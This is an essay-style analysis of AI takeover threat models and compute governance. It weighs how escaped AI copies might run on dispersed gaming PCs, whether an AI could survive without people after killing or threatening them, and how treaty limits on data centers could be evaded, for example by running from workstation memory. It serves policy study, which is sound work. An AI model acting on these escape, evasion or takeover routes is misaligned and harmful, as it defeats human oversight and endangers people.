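The people trying to stop the AI would have far more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, there were 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025. If each ran 57.5 agents and nothing else, that would be 86 million copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is more than 800 for every agent on the 100,000 gaming PCs, and the agents on GB300s would be running a stronger model.

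The difference also grows with time. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, an escaped population would have to more than triple its hardware every year to keep its share.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks defenders could use such an advantage too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he replies to a scenario in which an AI covers much of the world with factories and solar farms by 2030. If the strongest AI could do that, he argues, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters that protect people from engineered diseases. The argument is sound if both AIs start at the same time and people let both of them build. But defenders have to protect every building that matters from an attacker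 who needs to release only one pathogen, and they may not begin until people are ill.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that the ability to destroy does not depend on being more capable than the defenders. For example, a virus is just as deadly if a better virologist works across town. He also argues that stronger defenders may not use their advantage.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) adds that defending AIs may lack resources and that people may not trust them enough to let them act. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI or relying on friendly AIs that people can't correct.

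The law might hold defenders back too. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI under human control has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. An escaped AI can break into a stranger's computer and install a copy of itself, but a security company's AI usually can't legally break in to delete that copy.

Byrnes is persuasive about destruction but much less so about control. An AI that wants to govern has to defeat everyone else who is trying to, and a hidden workforce of 100,000 small models would be badly outmatched. The AI might try to avoid this contest by killing its opponents with a weapon they can't stop, but it would then have to survive without them, unless it didn't care about surviving. If it only threatened to use the weapon, its opponents would still be alive to look for its computers.

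### Surviving without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, proposed a milestone called self-sufficiency. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This includes maintaining the hardware as well as the software, so robots would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out chips, and eventually mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and build new factories. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon lose its electricity.

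The number of copies that can run depends on how many chips each one needs. Byrnes's story of a lone robot that builds others from salvaged car parts works only if a robot needs few chips. If controlling one robot took 10,000 chips, all the AI hardware in the world in January 2026 could have controlled about 1,500 robots, far too few to run an industrial economy. That hardware needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder, so the chips for one robot would use nearly 7 megawatts. At one chip per robot, the same hardware could control 15 million robots, and a few solar panels could power the first one.

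Estimates of the minimum hardware for a human-level AI don't settle whether the world's chips could run enough copies for a takeover. Cannell's figure for brain-like wiring works out to 200 H100s per copy, at which the world's chips could run 75,000 robots. Byrnes suggests that one AI might supervise several robots if simpler software handled routine movements and passed hard decisions to the AI. That would multiply the number of robots under every estimate, but it still wouldn't allow millions of robots if each copy needed 10,000 chips.

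An AI with enough chips would still need robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that people can copy software almost instantly, but workers have to build each robot from physical parts in a factory. An AI that killed those workers too early would have only the robots they had already made.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. She expects companies to automate chip production as soon as AIs can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. If so, people would build most of what the AIs needed, in large, visible factories.

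In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra also suggests tracking less demanding milestones, such as how many people a population of AIs would still need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could simply follow the AI's instructions. This matters because a takeover doesn't have to kill everyone. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control while people still did essential physical work for them.

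## Deciding how much reassurance data-center concentration gives

Governments can inspect a data center, limit what its owners train there, or cut its power, but they can't do the same to millions of home computers. So the value of controlling data centers depends on whether a dangerous AI needs one and, if it does, how long that will remain true.

### What control achieves under each outcome

If a dangerous AI will always need a large site, control over data centers is about as reliable as the people exercising it. An escaped copy would have nowhere else to run, and a thief couldn't do much with stolen weights. People could still fail to notice a dangerous AI, refuse to switch off a profitable one, or rent it a site without knowing who the customer was. A single copy seems unlikely to need a large site, since one copy of today's largest models probably fits in a rack. The need is more plausible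 for a takeover that relies on many copies, because hundreds of millions of them would require data centers however small each one is.

If a dangerous AI needs a large data center only for some years, controlling those sites gives protection only for that long. During that time, authorities can stop companies from training a dangerous model, or make them guard it closely once it exists. But monitoring data centers doesn't stop the AI's hardware needs from falling, so it only postpones the danger unless people use the time to build defenses, protect weights or slow that fall. The protection can also end early if someone steals a frontier model's weights.

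If dispersed hardware can already run a dangerous model, watching data centers won't show where the copies are, and nobody could count on stopping the model by shutting data centers down. Controlling data centers is still useful. Large training runs take thousands of chips, so this control can prevent the training of more dangerous models. It also keeps most of the world's computing power away from the escaped AI and available to the people fighting it.

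### Who expects which outcome

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are among the optimists. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", they propose AI chips with a built-in security processor that can prove what the chip has been doing. They accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of computing power outside the system. But they expect the system to govern the most powerful models, which they think are the most likely source of international security risks.

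That view depends on the danger threshold rising with the frontier, so that whatever runs on a few unregistered chips is too weak to matter much. One threat on their own list is a problem for this view. An attacker might have to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, which could then run on any unregistered machine that was large enough.

Other optimists expect small machines to run dangerous models eventually, but only after defenders have gained a large lead. Buterin, for example, argues that the second-strongest AI could protect people from the strongest. His argument depends less on hardware estimates than on whether defenders turn their lead in computing power into working air filters, secure software and vaccines before small machines can run dangerous models.

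Byrnes and Yudkowsky are the clearest pessimists. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says that if roughly one gaming PC is enough to run human-level AI, governing it would take extraordinary measures such as totalitarian surveillance. Some people want human-level AI invented sooner, before chips that could run it become widespread, to avoid what they call a "compute overhang". Byrnes thinks this argument carries very little weight if a gaming PC is enough, because the hardware is already in people's homes.

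Byrnes's pessimism depends on the brain estimate and on a kind of AI that nobody has built. People who say that dangerous AI already runs on home computers usually mean AI that people could misuse. Their claim assumes a low threshold for danger and could be true even if the brain estimate were wrong.

A middle group thinks concentration gives governments time to act. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a halt that could last decades, and they think it would work if governments adopted it soon. They also warn that, on current trends in training efficiency, consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous". Their position depends on the rate of efficiency gains and on governments acting before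 anyone has trained a dangerous model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that rogue actors will get AI that can do the work of hackers and virologists. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, their plan has states deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, and keep chips, weights and algorithmic secrets away from rogue actors. The threat of sabotage works best against large, visible projects. Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors gets harder as it needs less hardware.

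Someone can believe that small hardware will eventually be enough and still support limits on large hardware. Yudkowsky guesses that a 1995 home computer might be enough in the end, yet he and Soares suggest in their book that there should be international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024. Even if a century of clever programming could get a dangerous system running on a home computer, training the first one with current methods would take a lot of chips. One participant in an online debate about such limits thought the first world-endangering AI would probably take more computing to train than GPT-4 did, but wasn't confident of it.

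### The timing argument

Byrnes also considers an argument that his estimate doesn't matter. It holds that the first human-level AIs will presumably be so inefficient that they can barely run on the biggest cluster available. Efficient versions will come later, when powerful AI already exists. If people are still alive by then, they will have AI helpers that do what people intend and can advise them on what to do about human-level AI on gaming PCs.

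He has two replies. The first is that the first dangerous AI may not come from the biggest cluster, because a startup or a university group might find the key idea. They might first get it to human level on their own machines, before rewriting it to run across thousands of chips or explaining it well enough to attract huge investments. In that case the first dangerous AI would be small from the start.

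He also replies that people should still think now about what happens next, even if they will have helpers later. His doubts about stronger defenders apply to the helpers too, so small, careless groups could still build dangerous AIs.

The first reply is fairly weak for language models, since the biggest spenders have usually reached new capabilities first. It is much stronger if human-level AI needs a new idea of the kind Byrnes expects. The second reply applies either way. It shows that anyone whose plan relies on the helpers has to explain what the helpers would do and who would let them do it, but it doesn't show that the helpers would fail.

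Another weakness of the timing argument is that its picture of the first AI doesn't fit language models well, because they need a giant cluster for training but not for running. Mistral Large 4 took 4,000 GPUs to train and runs on eight. If the first dangerous AI is a language model, one copy may fit in a rack on the day its developer finishes it. The helpers might then have a few years before a model of equal ability ran on a gaming card, but no time before a stolen copy could run on somebody's servers.

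The timing argument also assumes that people survive the first dangerous AI and can trust the helpers. It moves the problem from gaming PCs back to the largest clusters, where control over data centers is most useful. Anyone who accepts it therefore has more reason to want that control, at least at first.

### Where a draft treaty puts the line

MIRI's draft treaty shows what control might look like. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². To enforce this, it would require owners to keep any connected group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

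Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be impractical. The limit would also not affect hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

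The other reason is that small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy with 10,000. They aren't sure about 1,000, and they expect it to be quite difficult below 100. So they already expect trouble enforcing a limit of 16 chips, and they say the limit might have to fall to 8.

The memory limit was added later. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cheat could spread one training run over thousands of small groups of chips connected by the internet, each too small to register. The treaty already banned this, but an inspector who found one group couldn't easily prove that it belonged to a network. The author simulated such training, extrapolating from smaller published experiments. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost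 of secretly training a frontier-scale model and required five times as many sites, and therefore more technicians who might report the operation.

Some people find the limit far too strict. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, none of which had caused a catastrophe. MIRI replies that nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous model, and the same amount of training produces a better model each year. That is a reasonable case for a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how large the margin has to be.

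For *running* models, the limit is quite generous. The table applies it to hardware and models from earlier sections.

| Hardware in one place | Chip memory | Monitored? | What it could run at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 24 GB | No | A 27-billion-parameter model |
| Fifty RTX 4090s | 1,200 GB | No | Mistral Large 4 |
| One server with eight H100s | 640 GB | No | Mistral Large 4 |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at the limit | About 70 agents using Mistral Large 4 |
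| One server with eight B200s | About 1.5 TB | Yes | Kimi K3 |

Kimi K3 is the smallest model so far to finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack, and its weights take up 1.4 TB, which happens to be slightly over the limit. An equally capable model would need to be only about a tenth smaller for its weights to fit on unmonitored chips, and that reduction would take about a month even at the slower of the two rates used earlier. An AI could probably avoid the limit today by running slowly from a workstation's ordinary memory, since the treaty counts only the memory of AI chips.

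Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to prevent training, and they say governments must act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that, governments would have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. They also accept that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models that are already public, so the treaty only limits further training of those models. If one of today's open-weight models turned out to be dangerous with a better harness, the treaty would do little about it.

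### Whether to regulate consumer chips

If a dangerous AI came to need only a few gaming cards, governments could try to control those as well. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they could limit sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs and perhaps require monitoring of some of them. The paper rates the technological readiness of these measures as low, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Its authors hope to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous activities take very little computing power.

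An exemption would be most dangerous in those circumstances, and monitoring would be hardest, because people would already have both the models and the machines. The authors would therefore rather prevent those circumstances from arising, by restricting the release of the most capable open-weight models, protecting the weights of closed ones, and banning some research into better algorithms.

They also mention models that run only on specific hardware. A thief couldn't easily run a stolen copy on a gaming PC or an ordinary server, so the model's hardware footprint would stay large even if its file was small. But they rate this idea's readiness as low too.

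Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards from their system of secure chips, which fits their view that the most powerful models matter most. They also want governments to monitor and renegotiate the thresholds for which chips count as relevant to AI, so an exemption wouldn't have to be permanent. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, likewise lets an international agency lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms.

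Each time a limit is lowered, it covers more people. One hobbyist who commented on such proposals has used old server parts in a home computer since 2016 because they were cheaper than equally powerful new ones. The hobbyist expected to keep upgrading that way and objected to any chip that controlled what its owner could run. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and they think it would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

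### Stopping progress before home computers become dangerous

MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, including work on more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given capability falls threefold a year, so the treaty's limit would have to fall just as fast to give the same protection. The limit starts at sixteen H100s, equivalent to about 96 RTX 4090s. By a rough calculation, it would reach a single gaming card after ln 96 ÷ ln 3 = 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years. At Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year, it would take about 2.5 years. Gaming PCs wouldn't necessarily be dangerous by then, because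 the limit starts with a safety margin, but the reason for exempting them would no longer hold.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They admit that the treaty would fail if a completely different approach to AI succeeded with far less computing, which is the case Byrnes worries about.

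Some people doubt that research bans would work. A commenter in one discussion guessed that officials could slow algorithmic progress by half at most, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would gain the most. The commenter was much more confident in controls on chips and chip factories, which are physical objects. Slowing progress by half would still help, since it would turn the 4.2 years into 8.4.

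The opening post in a 2026 LessWrong exchange suggested that bans on data centers or powerful GPUs, about as intrusive as the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, might seriously slow AI. But it argued that much more invasive measures would eventually be necessary, because people would become able to train superintelligence on a laptop.

Another commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, disagreed. He thought chip improvements alone would take more than a century to make this possible. If home computers were about to become dangerous, governments could first stop chips and algorithms from improving. If the danger was decades away, engineers could use the time to design computers that protected their owners' privacy but blocked dangerous programs. He suggested that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only *signed code*, meaning programs carrying a digital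 mark of approval, as phones and game consoles already do.

Nick Tarleton replied that this would restrict what a great many people could do with their own machines. He noted that phones and consoles are different because no law requires their restrictions and people can easily buy an unrestricted computer instead. He granted that the rule would be less invasive if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply.

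Another commenter thought a century was far too long, because better algorithms and laptop chips designed for AI would shorten the wait. They added that a dangerous project wouldn't have to fit on a laptop, and that even a machine a thousand times as powerful as one would hardly count as a data center. They expected that in 10 to 15 years people could train models better than the current frontier on such machines. Habryka answered that governments could stop algorithms from improving for that long, and that keeping people from buying a million dollars' worth of frontier hardware doesn't require a surveillance state. The commenter replied that researchers can improve algorithms using small experiments, and that the same kind of hardware has many uses besides AI.

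They also disagreed about what nuclear controls show. Habryka credited the IAEA with curtailing research into cheaper ways to make nuclear weapons. Another participant pointed out that scientists can freely study and publish the basic physics of laser techniques that might one day make uranium enrichment much easier, and that the authorities would step in only when someone began building an enrichment system. Habryka thought a similar rule for AI would be enough, since it would scare off large investors. He was about 85% confident that stopping industrial-scale investment would prevent dangerous AI from reaching home computers, because independent researchers wouldn't develop it any time soon. He made an exception for a sudden breakthrough in training efficiency, and said it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one.

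Tarleton thought it more likely that someone could find a far more efficient kind of AI through theory alone. He also distinguished an AI that one PC can handle only after expensive experiments elsewhere from one that needs no such experiments. He thought Byrnes predicted the first and Habryka assumed it, while the opening post predicted the second. If the experiments are necessary, limits on data centers can keep dangerous AI off home computers by preventing those experiments. If they aren't, the limits would block only the most expensive route, and someone with a good idea and an ordinary computer could still take a cheaper one.
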